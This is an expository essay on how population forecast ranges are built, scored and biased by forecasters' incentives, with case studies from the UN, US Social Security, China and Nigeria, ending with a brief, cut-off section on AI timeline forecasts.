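Suppose that the forecast errors for each of 100 countries have a standard deviation of 1 million people. (If errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, about two-thirds of them are within one standard deviation of the centre and 95% are within two.) Suppose also that each country's high variant is 1 million above its central figure, which gives it about one chance in six of being exceeded. The world's high variant is then 100 million above the central total. The chance of exceeding it depends on the correlation r between countries'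 errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together:

standard deviation of the total = s × √(N + N × (N − 1) × r)

Here N is the number of countries and s is the standard deviation for each.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the total | Chance of exceeding the world's high variant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | practically none |
| 0.1 | 33 million | 1 in 800 |
| 0.375 | 62 million | 1 in 19 |
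| 1 | 100 million | 1 in 6 |

In *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a National Research Council panel found that the UN's forecast errors for different world regions since 1970 were only weakly correlated, with a median correlation of 0.08. The panel then simulated 10,000 futures with errors like those in four UN forecasts from 1973 to 1994. The table compares the resulting 95% ranges for 50 years ahead with the gap between the UN's high and low variants, both as percentages of the central figure. The first two rows are medians.

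| | Simulated 95% range | Gap between UN variants |
|---|---|---|
| 13 large countries | 73% | 31% |
| 10 regions | 45% | 32% |
| World | 22% | 32% |

The UN's uncertainty range, relative to population, is nearly the same width for the world as for individual countries, although errors partly cancel when countries are added together. The range was therefore much too narrow for most countries and wider than necessary for the world.

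The National Research Council compared the variants from nine rounds of UN projections with actual populations between 1965 and 1995. The world total was between the low and high variants in 70% of cases. This share was only half for projections 5 or 10 years ahead, but nearly all for those 15 or more years ahead. For seven regions, the share was under 20% at 5 years and rose to 40% at 20 years or more. The variants start from a single figure and spread apart slowly, so they leave almost no room for early errors.

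Variants can be even more misleading about age structure. In the US Census Bureau's 1992 projections for 2050, the high and low figures were 26% above and below the middle one for people of working age, and 27% for people over 65. But the ratio between the two groups varied by only 3%, because the highest series had more people in both. Pension planners, who needed that ratio most, would have seen almost no uncertainty in it.

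### Three ways to build a range

One way to attach probabilities is to assume that forecasters will be about as wrong as they were before. In *The Accuracy of Population Projections*, Stoto (1979) measured past errors in a form that did not depend on the size of the population or the length of the projection, so he could pool many forecasts. The error in the annual growth rate works like this. If past growth-rate errors had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points (a made-up figure), the 95% range for 20 years ahead would be:

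central figure × e^(±1.96 × 0.003 × 20) = 89% to 112% of the central figure

Stoto found that the errors in a sample of US Census Bureau and UN projections had a fairly stable distribution, and used that distribution to give ranges for the US population up to 2000. The National Research Council's simulations, which also used past errors, gave a 95% range of 7.9 to 10.9 billion for world population in 2050.

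Another way to set a range is to ask experts, as Wolfgang Lutz and his colleagues at IIASA did. The experts chose high and low values for fertility, mortality and migration in 13 world regions, meant to cover about 90% of possible futures. Lutz's team then drew values at random and ran the cohort-component method on each draw. According to the National Research Council, the experts made judgements only up to the early 2030s, and the forecasters supplied the rest. Every simulated fertility path ran parallel to the central one, so none contained a baby boom followed by a bust. IIASA's 1996 range for 2050 was 8.1 to 11.9 billion, about 30% wider than the Council's range.

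Experts are often too confident about such limits. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Raftery, 2014) cites a study of seventy years of life-expectancy forecasts, in which leading demographers repeatedly expected life expectancy to reach a ceiling soon, but it kept rising.

The third method fits a statistical model to past fertility and mortality, then simulates thousands of futures with random variation like that in the data. The 95% range covers the middle 95% of the simulated populations. Ronald Lee and Shripad Tuljapurkar did this for the United States in 1994. The method needs long records, which few poor countries have, so the UN's Bayesian model also uses other countries' histories. The UN released experimental results in November 2012 and its first official probabilistic projections on 11 July 2014. *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* describes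 an early version of the model, which gave an 80% range of 96 to 184 million people for Egypt in 2100.

Methods for calculating uncertainty ranges can give very different widths for the same country, and only comparing the ranges with outcomes can show which widths are right. *Evaluating Probabilistic Population Forecasts* (Keilman, 2020) compares two 80% ranges for France about 46 years ahead, one 25.7 million people wide and the other 6.9 million. *A new approach to probabilistic population forecasting with an application to Estonia* (Swanson and Tayman, 2025) takes the uncertainty from a simple time-series model of population density and applies it to existing projections. Its ranges for the world are wider than the UN's, and its 95% range for Estonia in 2050 extends 42% either side of the central figure.

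### Scoring a range

The simplest measure is coverage:

coverage = outcomes inside their ranges / all outcomes

Coverage of 80% ranges should be close to 80%, but a forecaster could achieve that without any skill by giving four absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one. The interval score also takes account of width:

interval score = (u − l) + (2 / α) × miss

Here l and u are the ends of the range, α is the probability the forecaster assigns to outcomes outside it, and the miss is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end (zero if the outcome is inside). Lower scores are better. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each million people in the miss adds 10 points. Raising the upper end by a million adds 1 point for the extra width but removes 10 points if the outcome is still above the range. These effects balance on average when the outcome has a 10% chance of being above the range.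 The same holds for the lower end, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving her true 80% range.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades the whole distribution instead of one range:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the population will be at most x. H(x) is 0 for values of x below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards, which is what a perfect forecast would have given. An equivalent formula is easier to interpret:

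CRPS = average distance from a simulated value to the outcome − half the average distance between two simulated values

For a forecast with no uncertainty, this is just the absolute error.

Suppose two forecasters both expect a country to have 50 million people. One gives an 80% range of 49 to 51 million, and the other gives an 80% range of 44 to 56 million. Both use normal distributions.

| Outcome (millions) | Interval score, narrow | Interval score, wide | CRPS, narrow | CRPS, wide |
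|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5 | 2 | 12 | 0.31 | 1.12 |
| 52 | 12 | 12 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| 53 | 22 | 12 | 2.56 | 1.84 |

The narrow range scores much better if the outcome is 50.5 million and worse if it is 53 million. At 52 million, the interval scores are equal and the wide range has a slightly better CRPS. A single outcome is weak evidence of which forecaster was better calibrated, so these scores are most useful when averaged over many forecasts.

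### The UN model's test

Before the UN adopted its Bayesian model, the modellers fitted it to data for 1950–1990 and projected the populations of 159 countries for 1990–2010. Keilman reports that about 80% of the outcomes fell inside the 80% ranges and about 95% inside the 95% ranges. The review *Bayesian demography 250 years after Bayes* also concludes that validation tests suggest the UN's models are well calibrated.

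This is a good result, but the test was easier than forecasting in 1990 would have been. The modellers reasonably left out 38 countries with generalised HIV epidemics, about 10% of the world's population, because mortality there follows a different pattern. But some of those countries had the largest mortality surprises of the period, and a forecaster in 1990 could not have known which countries to leave out. The modellers also knew what had happened between 1990 and 2010 when they designed the equations, even though they withheld those years when fitting them.

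The UN's early ranges also left out uncertainty about migration and the starting population. The modellers write that this does not seem to have caused serious miscalibration. But their test could not have revealed a problem with starting populations if it used later estimates of the 1990 population as its starting point, as is usual.

### France, the Netherlands and Norway

Keilman evaluated forecasts that demographers had published before the outcomes were known, and believed he was the first to do so. His main source was Uncertain Population of Europe, a project that simulated 3,000 futures for each of 18 countries, starting from 2003. He added an official Dutch forecast from 2000 and a Norwegian one from 1996.

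The table gives the interval scores 15 years ahead, as percentages of the expected population. The official Dutch forecast used a 67% range, so its score isn't strictly comparable with the others.

| Forecast | Interval score |
|---|---|
| Netherlands, official | 4.9 |
| Netherlands, European project | 5.3 |
| France, European project (starting population corrected) | 6.9 |
| Norway, 1996 forecast | 23.1 |
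| Norway, European project | 51.3 |

The Dutch population left both ranges for a few years before 2011 and then returned. The French forecast started from a population that was 467,000 too low. This error was less than 1% of the total, but the ranges for the first years were so narrow that it put the actual population outside them. Correcting the starting population improved the 2005 score, which compares the squared error with the stated variance, from 49.6 to 5.2.

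Both Norwegian forecasts were too low because far more workers arrived from Eastern Europe after the European Union expanded. The scores imply that Norway's population in 2018 was nearly 8%, or about three standard deviations, above the European project's central figure. Under a normal distribution, the chance of an error that large in either direction is 1 in 370.

Keilman concludes that the European project did better than the older forecasts for both the Netherlands and Norway because its ranges were narrower, but this is doubtful for Norway. He relies partly on a modified interval score that multiplies both the width and the miss by α. Under that rule, narrowing an 80% range by a million people always reduces the width penalty by 0.2 points and adds at most 0.2 points to the penalty for a miss, so claiming more certainty never worsens a forecaster's expected score. On the standard interval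 score, the 1996 forecast's penalty was less than half the European project's at the same horizon. However, the 1996 forecast had an easier target, since its fifteenth year was 2011, before many of the migrants had come. For 2018, the two scores were similar, 56.4 and 51.3, although the older forecast was made 22 years ahead instead of 15.

In *Assessing the Accuracy of Probabilistic Population Forecasts*, Alho and Keilman (2026) evaluated births, deaths and migration separately in a Norwegian forecast for 2003–2023. They inferred the forecast for each component from changes in the projected numbers at selected ages, then scored it with the deviance, a measure of how poorly a forecast distribution fits the outcome. The migration forecasts were consistently the least accurate. Over 20 years, the birth forecasts were more accurate than those for deaths at ages 80 and over, but less accurate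 than those for deaths below age 75. Beyond 20 years, the birth forecasts seemed to get worse much faster than the death forecasts, which matters for ranges that extend to 2100 because they depend mostly on births.

### Correcting ranges with past errors

If a model's ranges have been too narrow, forecasters can widen them to match its past errors. Duerst, Schöley and colleagues tried this for Finnish fertility in *Calibrating Probabilistic Forecast Paths on Past Forecast Errors*, a 2024 working paper from the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research. Their main model assumes that women will gradually stop postponing births, which lets annual fertility recover. They worked out what it would have forecast for Finland, Sweden and Norway in past decades, fitted a distribution to the errors, and adjusted 5,000 simulated futures to match that distribution.

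The table shows how often the ranges contained the outcome over 47 years, including the ranges from a simple model that keeps birth rates at their latest level.

| Stated probability | Main model, unadjusted | Main model, adjusted | Constant rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 73% | 91% | 82% |
| 90% | 65% | 84% | 77% |
| 80% | 47% | 75% | 70% |

The adjusted 95% ranges were also narrower on average, at 0.66 instead of 0.77 children per woman. The original ranges had been too narrow in the first years and then widened too quickly. The adjusted ones started wider and grew more slowly, and their average interval score fell from 2.38 to 0.98.

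These results probably overstate the improvement. For Finland and Sweden, the adjustment used errors up to 2021 and the test covered 1976 to 2022, so nearly every test year had already been used to set the ranges. Only Denmark's data were not used in the adjustment.

The adjustment also assumes that the model's past bias will continue. Because the model had tended to overestimate fertility, the adjustment lowered its central forecast for Finland in 2070 from 1.56 to 1.44 children per woman. This correction is right if the model tends to forecast recoveries that do not happen. But if the overestimates came mostly from one unexpected fall shared by neighbouring countries, the new forecast may be too low.

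### Errors too large for a bell curve

A range can contain the outcome as often as it should and still give a poor idea of how large the misses will be. *Estimating the Range of Uncertainty in Future Development* (Shlyakhter and Kammen, early 1990s) compared population projections, energy demand projections, and measurements of physical constants with later values. It found that large errors were much too common to fit a normal distribution. *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994) included national population projections in a similar analysis and described the large errors with an exponential distribution, whose tails shrink much more slowly than those of a normal distribution. The table shows how much this difference can matter when both distributions have the same standard deviation.

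| Error larger than | Normal | Exponential in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 1 in 22 | 1 in 17 |
| 3 standard deviations | 1 in 370 | 1 in 70 |
| 4 standard deviations | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 290 |
| 5 standard deviations | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 1,200 |

Such tails appear when forecasters sometimes misjudge uncertainty. Suppose the stated standard deviation is correct for 90% of forecasts, but the true one is three times as large for the other 10%. The chance of an error larger than three stated standard deviations is then about 1 in 29, instead of 1 in 370.

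Some of the excess of extreme errors in population projections could come from how analysts measure them. A projection with only high and low variants has no standard deviation, so the analyst must infer one from the variants, and a smaller value makes every error look more extreme. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* found similar tails in 73 data sets with over 169,000 estimates and forecasts, but it measured how far individual judgements were from the consensus, which can itself be wrong.

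Forecasts of recent births in East Asia appear to contain errors of this kind. As a rough check, the table applies the equation that the UN first used for countries whose fertility had begun to recover, starting from actual rates in South Korea and China. In each five-year period, the equation closed 11% of the gap between a country's fertility rate and 2.1 children per woman, and added a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.10. The modellers estimated these numbers from 54 five-year periods in 21 countries, 19 of them European.

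| | Starting rate | Central forecast | 95% range | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2015 to 2025 | 1.24 | 1.42 | 1.16 to 1.68 | about 0.8 |
| China, 2020 to 2025 | 1.3 | 1.39 | 1.19 to 1.58 | 1.0 or less |

Both outcomes are at least about four standard deviations below the central forecast. Replacing 2.1 with 1.62, the UN's current average long-run level, lowers the bottoms of the ranges only to 1.06 and 1.14.

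The ranges that the UN published may have come closer to the outcome than these, because its model still treated South Korea as a country in decline, which allows a further fall, and because the equation describes five-year averages, which vary less than single years. The check still shows that the ups and downs of European fertility were a poor guide to how far fertility could fall in East Asia. South Korea's rate fell by 0.52 between 2015 and 2023, so a low variant half a child below any steady or rising central path would also have been too high.

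### Two hundred countries are not two hundred tests

A coverage figure for 159 countries may reflect far fewer than 159 independent observations, because a pandemic, a recession or a new contraceptive can affect many countries at once. In the extreme case where all errors move together, perfectly calibrated 80% ranges would contain every country's outcome in 80% of test periods and no country's outcome in the other 20%, so each test period would count as a single observation.

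Real cases are in between. If c is the correlation between hits, meaning how far one country's being inside its range makes it likelier that another is too, the effective number of tests is:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × c)

If the average correlation between countries is 0.05 (a made-up value), 159 countries are equivalent to about 18 independent ones. With a true coverage of 80%, the measured coverage would then typically be off by 9 or 10 percentage points, compared with 3 if all 159 were independent. The UN model's good result would fit a true coverage of 70% almost as well as one of 80%. Keilman makes the same objection, using Africa's 56 countries as his example. Hits (outcomes inside the stated range) are usually less correlated than forecast errors, so the problem may be milder, but testing more countries over the same twenty years does not remove it.

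Ignoring the dependence between countries' errors can also make the range for the world total too narrow, and checking coverage for individual countries cannot reveal this. In the earlier example with 100 countries, a correlation of 0.1 raised the standard deviation of the world total from 10 million to 33 million. If a modeller got every country's range right but assumed that the errors were independent, her 95% range for the world total would contain the outcome only about 45% of the time.

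The UN's model avoids the worst of this problem because its countries share parameters that are themselves uncertain. But *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* acknowledges that fertility errors in different countries may be more closely related than the model allows, whereas errors in life expectancy show little remaining correlation. Fosdick and Raftery later modelled the connections between countries' fertility in a 2014 paper cited by the review *Probabilistic population forecasting*. A better test is to score totals or averages as well as their parts. *Probabilistic projection of subnational total fertility rates* checks forecasts for individual regions in 47 countries and for the average across each country's regions. The UN's range for the world total could be scored the same way, but there is only one total per year, and it is usually close to the previous year's.

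### From twenty years to eighty

The UN published its first official uncertainty ranges only twelve years ago, and nobody can check the ranges for 2100 against the outcome until that year. Older forecasts and tests on withheld data provide indirect evidence of how reliable such ranges are, but only for horizons of a few decades.

Short tests also capture different errors from long ones. In past country forecasts, inaccurate starting populations explained most of the variation in forecast error at five years but only 12% at thirty, when fertility mattered more. Fertility errors change total population slowly. China's birth rate in 2025 was about a tenth below the UN's forecast, but its population was less than 1% below. A population range can therefore contain the outcome after a few years even if the fertility forecast behind it is badly wrong.

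Testing the fertility ranges directly helps, but this test has a similar weakness. In the earlier example of a country recovering from 1.0 children per woman, lowering the long-run level from 1.62 to 1.33 changed the forecast by 0.22 children per woman after 50 years but by only 0.07 after 10. The 10-year difference is hard to distinguish from ordinary ups and downs in fertility.

The UN's 2014 estimate of the average long-run fertility level, based on 21 countries where fertility had recovered, practically ruled out values below 1.6. The 2024 estimate, based on 39 countries, has a central figure of 1.62 and a 95% range that goes down to 1.33. The two estimates cover different groups of countries and measure slightly different things, so the change doesn't prove that the first estimate was wrong. But it suggests that the early model was too confident about the number that most affects projections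 for 2100, even though its ranges had done well over twenty years.

Good short-range coverage is still useful because it suggests that a model has about the right amount of year-to-year variation, which is enough for many decisions. Raftery gives the example of a town considering closing a school. Because reopening a school is expensive, the town should look at a high but plausible enrolment forecast, such as one with a 10% chance of being exceeded. That decision depends on the next decade or two, for which calibration tests exist.

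A good short-range record rules out some bad models for the end of the century, but it doesn't establish which long-run fertility level is right. Poor short-range coverage doesn't necessarily mean poor long-range coverage either, since the UN's old variants missed the world total half the time at 5 and 10 years but hardly ever at 15 or more. Longer tests are possible where the records are good, as with the 47-year series for Finland and Sweden. But tests that start a year apart are nearly the same, so each country has provided little more than one independent result.

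## What forecasters gain or lose by being wrong

A demographer who publishes a range for 2100 will probably not live to see whether it was right. Even for shorter forecasts, as the National Research Council remarks, "there are no prizes for accuracy", because most forecasters have changed jobs or died before anyone can check. Their rewards come earlier, from employers, funders, colleagues and readers, some of whom prefer one number to another.

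### Pressure and reputation

The simplest incentive is money or power that depends on the forecast. If a government pays towns $500 a year for each expected resident, a forecast 10,000 people too high brings a town an extra $5 million a year. This incentive should produce errors that favour whoever commissions the forecast. The errors should be larger where more money is at stake and shrink if the government changes its formula.

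Reputation can push a forecast towards the consensus or away from it. Suppose most forecasters expect a population of 10 billion on some date, but one demographer's own model gives 9 billion. If she trusts the two equally, her honest forecast is 9.5 billion. In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen analysed how incentives can distort such a forecast. If she wants to look well informed and her audience takes forecasts at face value, she should move towards the consensus, perhaps to 9.8 billion. If only the most accurate forecaster is rewarded, she should exaggerate her difference from the consensus and say something like 9.1 billion, because she gains little from being right along with everyone else.

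Neither temptation leads forecasters to prefer high numbers over low ones. An analyst can detect both by comparing how far forecasts and outcomes fall from the consensus. In this example, the population will on average end up 0.3 billion further from the consensus than the cautious forecast is, but 0.4 billion closer to it than the bold one is.

*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999), by David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum, examines twenty years of forecasts of American economic growth. The consensus was more accurate than almost any individual forecaster, but many forecasters regularly strayed far from it, especially those whose employers gained most from publicity.

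Population forecasters get publicity long before the outcome is known, as Ehrlich did when his famine predictions made him famous. The UN and IIASA clearly did not copy each other. Their forecasts for 2100 later converged, which one would expect if both had exaggerated their differences, but also if each had simply been too confident in its own models.

### When a biased forecast is rational

A forecaster may also aim too high or too low on purpose because one kind of error does more harm than the other. Suppose a town has a 25% chance of having 90,000 people in 2050, a 50% chance of having 100,000 and a 25% chance of having 110,000. It must decide how large a water system to build. The town will spend $4,000 on emergency work for each person the system can't supply, and will waste $1,000 for each person's worth of unused capacity.

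| Build for | Average cost of shortages | Average cost of unused places | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | $40 million | $0 | $40 million |
| 100,000 | $10 million | $2.5 million | $12.5 million |
| 110,000 | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |

The town should build for 110,000 people, although the average forecast is 100,000. An extra place is worth building if the chance that someone will need it is greater than:

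cost of an unused place / (cost of an unused place + cost of a missing place) = 1,000 / 5,000 = 20%

If the planners publish 110,000 as their forecast, it will be too high three times in four, and their record will look like that of planners under pressure from developers. One difference is that a bias adopted because underestimating does more harm than overestimating should disappear as the forecast date approaches and the uncertainty shrinks. Another is that planners who chose the higher number deliberately can state their best guess separately.

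*Social Security*, a Congressional Research Service report (Huston 2023), describes how the US Congress changed taxes and benefits in 1977 and expected the changes to keep the pension programme solvent for about fifty years. By 1980 the trustees were warning that its retirement fund would be unable to pay full benefits by early 1982. When Congress legislated again in 1983, it used deliberately pessimistic assumptions for the early years and best estimates for the later ones.

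### Assumptions that outlive the evidence

The political scientist William Ascher reviewed American forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology in *Forecasting* (1978). He concluded that the core assumptions mattered more for accuracy than the sophistication of the method, and that forecasters often kept assumptions after the evidence had changed, which he called assumption drag.

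Assumption drag can occur even when forecasters have nothing to gain from it, because data arrive years late and at first nobody can tell a new trend from a temporary fluctuation. The errors it produces after turning points are always in the direction of the old trend, so over a long enough period some forecasts will be too high and others too low. Japan's repeated forecasts of a recovery in fertility fit this pattern.

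Assumption drag can get worse when critics treat every change of forecast as an admission of error, because forecasters then have a reason to revise slowly even when the evidence is clear.

### Telling an incentive from a mistake

The most informative comparison is between forecasters who use the same data but have different incentives. If their errors differ in line with those incentives, ignorance is a poor explanation. An analyst can also check whether errors change when incentives do, provided nothing else important changed at the same time.

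Checking whether the errors favour the sponsor is less informative, because an innocent error will do so about half the time. Even if a motive always produced favourable errors, finding a favourable bias would only double the odds that there was a motive.

### Social Security after 2000

The Social Security trustees have published forecasts since the early 1940s, but *Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in US Social Security Administration Forecasts* (Kashin, King and Soneji, 2015) was the first systematic comparison of those forecasts with the outcomes. It covers financial forecasts from 1978 onwards and life-expectancy forecasts from 1982 onwards. The table shows average errors in the cost rate, which is the programme's spending as a percentage of the wages it taxes. A negative error means the programme cost more than forecast.

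| | Forecasts of 1978–1999 | Forecasts from 2000 on |
|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | +0.05 points | −0.52 points |
| Five years ahead | +0.10 points | −1.38 points |

The population forecasts behind these figures also made the programme look healthier than it was. In 29 reports, the trustees gave a range for men's life expectancy at 65 in 2010, and only one of those ranges contained the actual figure. The 2010 report overestimated that year's births by about 315,000, or 8%. Forecasts of legal immigration were much less biased. Congress sets its level, so the agency's actuaries have less to decide.

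A companion paper, *Explaining Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in U.S. Social Security Administration Forecasts* (2015), draws on confidential interviews with people involved in the forecasts. Kashin and colleagues argue that the actuaries "hunkered down" as the political fight over replacing part of Social Security with private accounts intensified, and that they resisted justified changes along with political ones. The researchers do not accuse anyone of rigging the numbers.

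Their interviewees described an office that valued consistency over accuracy. When outside advisers pushed hard for a new assumption, the Chief Actuary sometimes moved part of the way toward it and then changed an unrelated assumption in the opposite direction, which left the solvency forecast almost unchanged. He had plenty of room to do this because until 2011 the office chose 210 long-run rates of mortality decline by judgement.

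The Social Security Administration replied in May 2015 that its errors followed changes in how fast mortality was falling. Death rates at ages 65 and over fell by 1.86% a year from 1968 to 1982, by 0.25% a year until 1999, and by 1.62% a year until 2010. Its near-term forecasts mostly extended recent trends, using data about four years old. Reports from the 1980s therefore greatly overestimated how long older women would live, and later reports underestimated how long retirees would live. The earlier error made the programme look more expensive than it was, which is evidence against a constant wish by the agency to make it look solvent.

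The agency also objected to the database that Kashin and colleagues used, in which life expectancy at 65 rose 0.4 years more between 1982 and 2010 than in the agency's own Medicare records. That gap is less than a third of the 1.3-year error for men in the 2005 report's forecast for 2010. Kashin and colleagues also repeated the demographic analysis with the agency's figures and found no important differences.

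A serving trustee, writing in the Mercatus Center's *The Social Security Trustees' Respectable Projection Record (Part 1)*, accepted the post-2000 pattern as "undeniably true" but mainly blamed the recession that began in December 2007. This is a strong argument about the cost rate, because a recession reduces taxable wages and most of the five-year forecasts made after 2000 were for 2008 or later. It explains the life expectancy errors less well. Kashin and colleagues calculate that the rise in unemployment could have lowered death rates by about 2.3%, but the errors correspond to 5.2% for men and 7.6% for women and had begun years earlier.

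The timing does not show whether politics caused the bias, because mortality began to fall faster after 1999, a new Chief Actuary took over in 2001, and the politics became more hostile at about the same time. Political pressure also existed under the previous Chief Actuary, Harry Ballantyne, when the financial forecasts were nearly unbiased. He recalled that cabinet staff used to ask for more optimistic assumptions and sometimes got changes.

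The errors did not clearly favour the government of the day either. President George W. Bush, who wanted private accounts, had more to gain from forecasts of early insolvency. The mortality assumptions also made little difference to the date when the trust funds were projected to run out. Meyerson (2015), in *Uncertainty in Financial Projections of Social Security*, reports that assuming the faster gains in life expectancy recommended by critics and advisers would have made that date only one or two years earlier.

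Comparisons with other forecasters are mixed. The agency's outside advisers, who had no past forecasts to defend, repeatedly recommended assuming a faster fall in death rates. But the Congressional Budget Office, which serves Congress, was at first more optimistic than the trustees. Goss (2016), the agency's own Chief Actuary, notes in his testimony *Social Security's Solvency Challenge* that the Budget Office's projected 75-year deficit was half the trustees' in 2004 and nearly double it in 2016. The Budget Office used the trustees' population forecasts until 2010, so the early comparison is not evidence about mortality or fertility forecasts.

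Goss told Congress that "long-term projections should not react quickly to annual data". Mortality data soon gave him some support. Death rates at 65 and over fell by 1.78% a year in 1999–2009 but by 0.48% a year in 2009–13, according to the Social Security Administration (2017). Goss reports that the head of the 2015 advisory panel was glad the trustees had not followed its advice to assume that death rates would fall faster.

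His caution worked badly in forecasting fertility. In 2016 he defended a long-run rate of 2.0 children per woman, partly because surveys showed that women still intended to have more than two. He also suggested that the fall in fertility since the recession might be temporary, but it continued. The trustees adopted 1.9 eight years after the Budget Office did.

The evidence therefore supports assumption drag, made worse by the office's wish to appear consistent, more than it supports political manipulation. The office also had little pressure to learn from its errors. In another critique, the Mercatus Center points out that most pension plans regularly compare their results with earlier projections and trace the differences to individual assumptions, which Social Security did not do.

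### New districts for 3.4 billion people

China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in July 2016 that local governments had planned more than 3,500 new urban districts with room for 3.4 billion people by 2030. It attributed the figure to the State Council, China's cabinet, and quoted an urban expert from the national planning agency who asked who would live there. The number came from central officials, who had their own reasons to rein in local borrowing and farmland loss. Without a breakdown by district, outsiders can't tell whether overlapping plans counted the same residents twice.

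Even so, the gap is too large for double counting to explain easily. China had about 1.4 billion people at the time, and the central government's population plan expected about 1.45 billion in 2030. Central and local planners had the same censuses but different incentives. Planning standards allowed cities roughly 100 square metres of building land per resident, so a plan for an extra million people could justify another 100 square kilometres. Local governments could then lease that land to developers, which was one of their main sources of income.

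This is the clearest case of incentives shaping forecasts, because forecasters with the same data disagreed in the direction of their interests. But some of the district plans may have been honest. If twenty towns each sincerely expect to attract the same million migrants, their plans add up to twenty million people. Such optimism can explain some of the excess, though officials had no reason to correct it under the land rules.

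Evidence on local growth forecasts elsewhere is less clear. Martin Wachs, who studied American transport planning, wrote around 1990 that planners had told him they revised forecasts until their superiors were satisfied. This is direct evidence of motive, though many of those forecasts were of passengers, not residents. Forecasts for booming towns can also be too high without any pressure on the forecaster. The demographer Stanley Smith and his colleagues tested simple extrapolations for American counties and states, and found that they tended to be too high for places that had grown fast and too low for places that had been shrinking.

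According to Data For India, the national committee's official projections have substantially overestimated Kerala's population since the 1980s, while its errors for some other large states have changed direction. No one obviously benefits from the overestimates, and no independent research has been published on their cause. Kerala's fertility fell unusually early and many of its people work abroad, so outdated assumptions are a more natural first guess than political pressure.

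### Counting people for money and seats in Nigeria

Political incentives can distort the census a forecast starts from. In Nigeria, population counts for 30% of the formula that divides the states' share of federal revenue, and it affects how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives. The government threw out the results of the 1962 and 1973 censuses after bitter disputes. In *Forecasting the Unknowable*, a paper for an American group that wants a smaller population, Grant (2003) writes that ethnic groups inflated past counts to increase their power.

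Nigeria's 2006 census counted about 9 million people in Lagos State, but the state government's own count that year gave 17.5 million. Lagos stood to gain money and seats from a higher number, at the expense of rival states. At least one of the counts must be badly wrong. The disagreement fits the parties' interests, but that doesn't show which count was more accurate.

UN demographers think the 1991 and 2006 censuses missed many people, whereas the national total should be too high if every state exaggerated its count. Officials can fail to reach remote households in one place while others invent residents elsewhere, so forecasters don't know whether their starting population is too high or too low.

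### Charges against the United Nations

Critics accuse the UN of bias from two sides. Some say that high population figures help to raise money for family planning. As Grant notes, the UN itself warned in its 2002 edition that the medium projection for poor countries was unrealistic unless efforts to provide family planning continued.

The overall pattern of forecast errors does not match the charge that the UN inflated its figures for this purpose. Inflation should have been especially clear in sub-Saharan Africa, where fertility was highest, but the National Research Council found that thirty-year population forecasts for that region were on average too low, and that longer-range fertility forecasts were also somewhat low. In most other regions, forecasters expected death rates to fall more slowly than they did, which by itself makes a population forecast too low. The forecasts for Latin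 America did include large overestimates.

The funding of other forecasters also makes the charge less plausible. IHME has received several hundred million dollars from the Gates Foundation, a major funder of contraception in poor countries, yet its world forecasts are the lowest of the three main groups. Low forecasts could also help the foundation, by suggesting that contraception works. If both high and low forecasts would serve the same sponsor, the direction of the errors is not evidence about motive.

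Grant makes the opposite charge, that the UN assumed a return to replacement fertility because it met "psychological and political needs" for stability. The 2002 edition projected that Europe's rate would rise from about 1.4 children per woman to 1.84 by 2050, which he said reflected "hope rather than experience". The direction of the errors fits his account, since governments are more comfortable with forecasts of a stable population than with forecasts of decline. But it fits assumption drag just as well. The UN lowered its assumed long-run fertility in steps as low fertility persisted, and no known change in political pressure explains the timing.

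The UN's methods now leave less room for pressure than Social Security's did. Since 2010, a published statistical model has produced the fertility projections, and outsiders can run the software. People still choose the model, and capping average long-run fertility at 2.1 was a judgement. But anyone can see that choice and test its effect, whereas an adjustment to one of Social Security's 210 mortality rates was very hard to notice. Neither charge against the UN has evidence comparable to the conflict between China's local and central plans.

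Grant's own expectations were wrong in the direction that favored his side of the argument. He called the UN's life-expectancy projections for the poorest countries "an act of faith" and thought it more reasonable to expect deaths to soar. The UN had projected that life expectancy would reach 75 in Bangladesh and 61 in Ethiopia by 2050. The UN estimates that by 2023 it was already about 75 in Bangladesh and 67 in Ethiopia.

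## AI timeline forecasts under the same tests

An AI timeline forecast gives a date, or a probability by a date, for AI reaching a defined level of capability. Most of these forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work people can do. AI timeline forecasts are about as old as computers. In 1950 Alan Turing expected that by 2000 machines would pass for human in about 30% of short conversations.

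### Early predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which could be reduced to a date for human-level AI. The dates were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 predictions labelled "expert", 21 placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

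Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions were within five years of the predictor's expected death, which is poor support for the theory.

Their best-known conclusion, that experts and non-experts make the same predictions, rests on a mistake. *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, points out that the column used to identify experts recorded how each person had reached the prediction. The futurist Ray Kurzweil therefore appears in both groups. Armstrong later regrouped the predictions by occupation. Of the predictions by people working specifically on AGI, 54% put AGI 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers.

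People who publish a date are also not typical of their field. In the early 1970s, Donald Michie surveyed dozens of computer scientists, most of whom did not expect human-level AI by 2014. The database counts his survey as a single prediction. The early record therefore reflects the views of people who chose to make predictions better than those of the whole field.

### Forecasts that have come due

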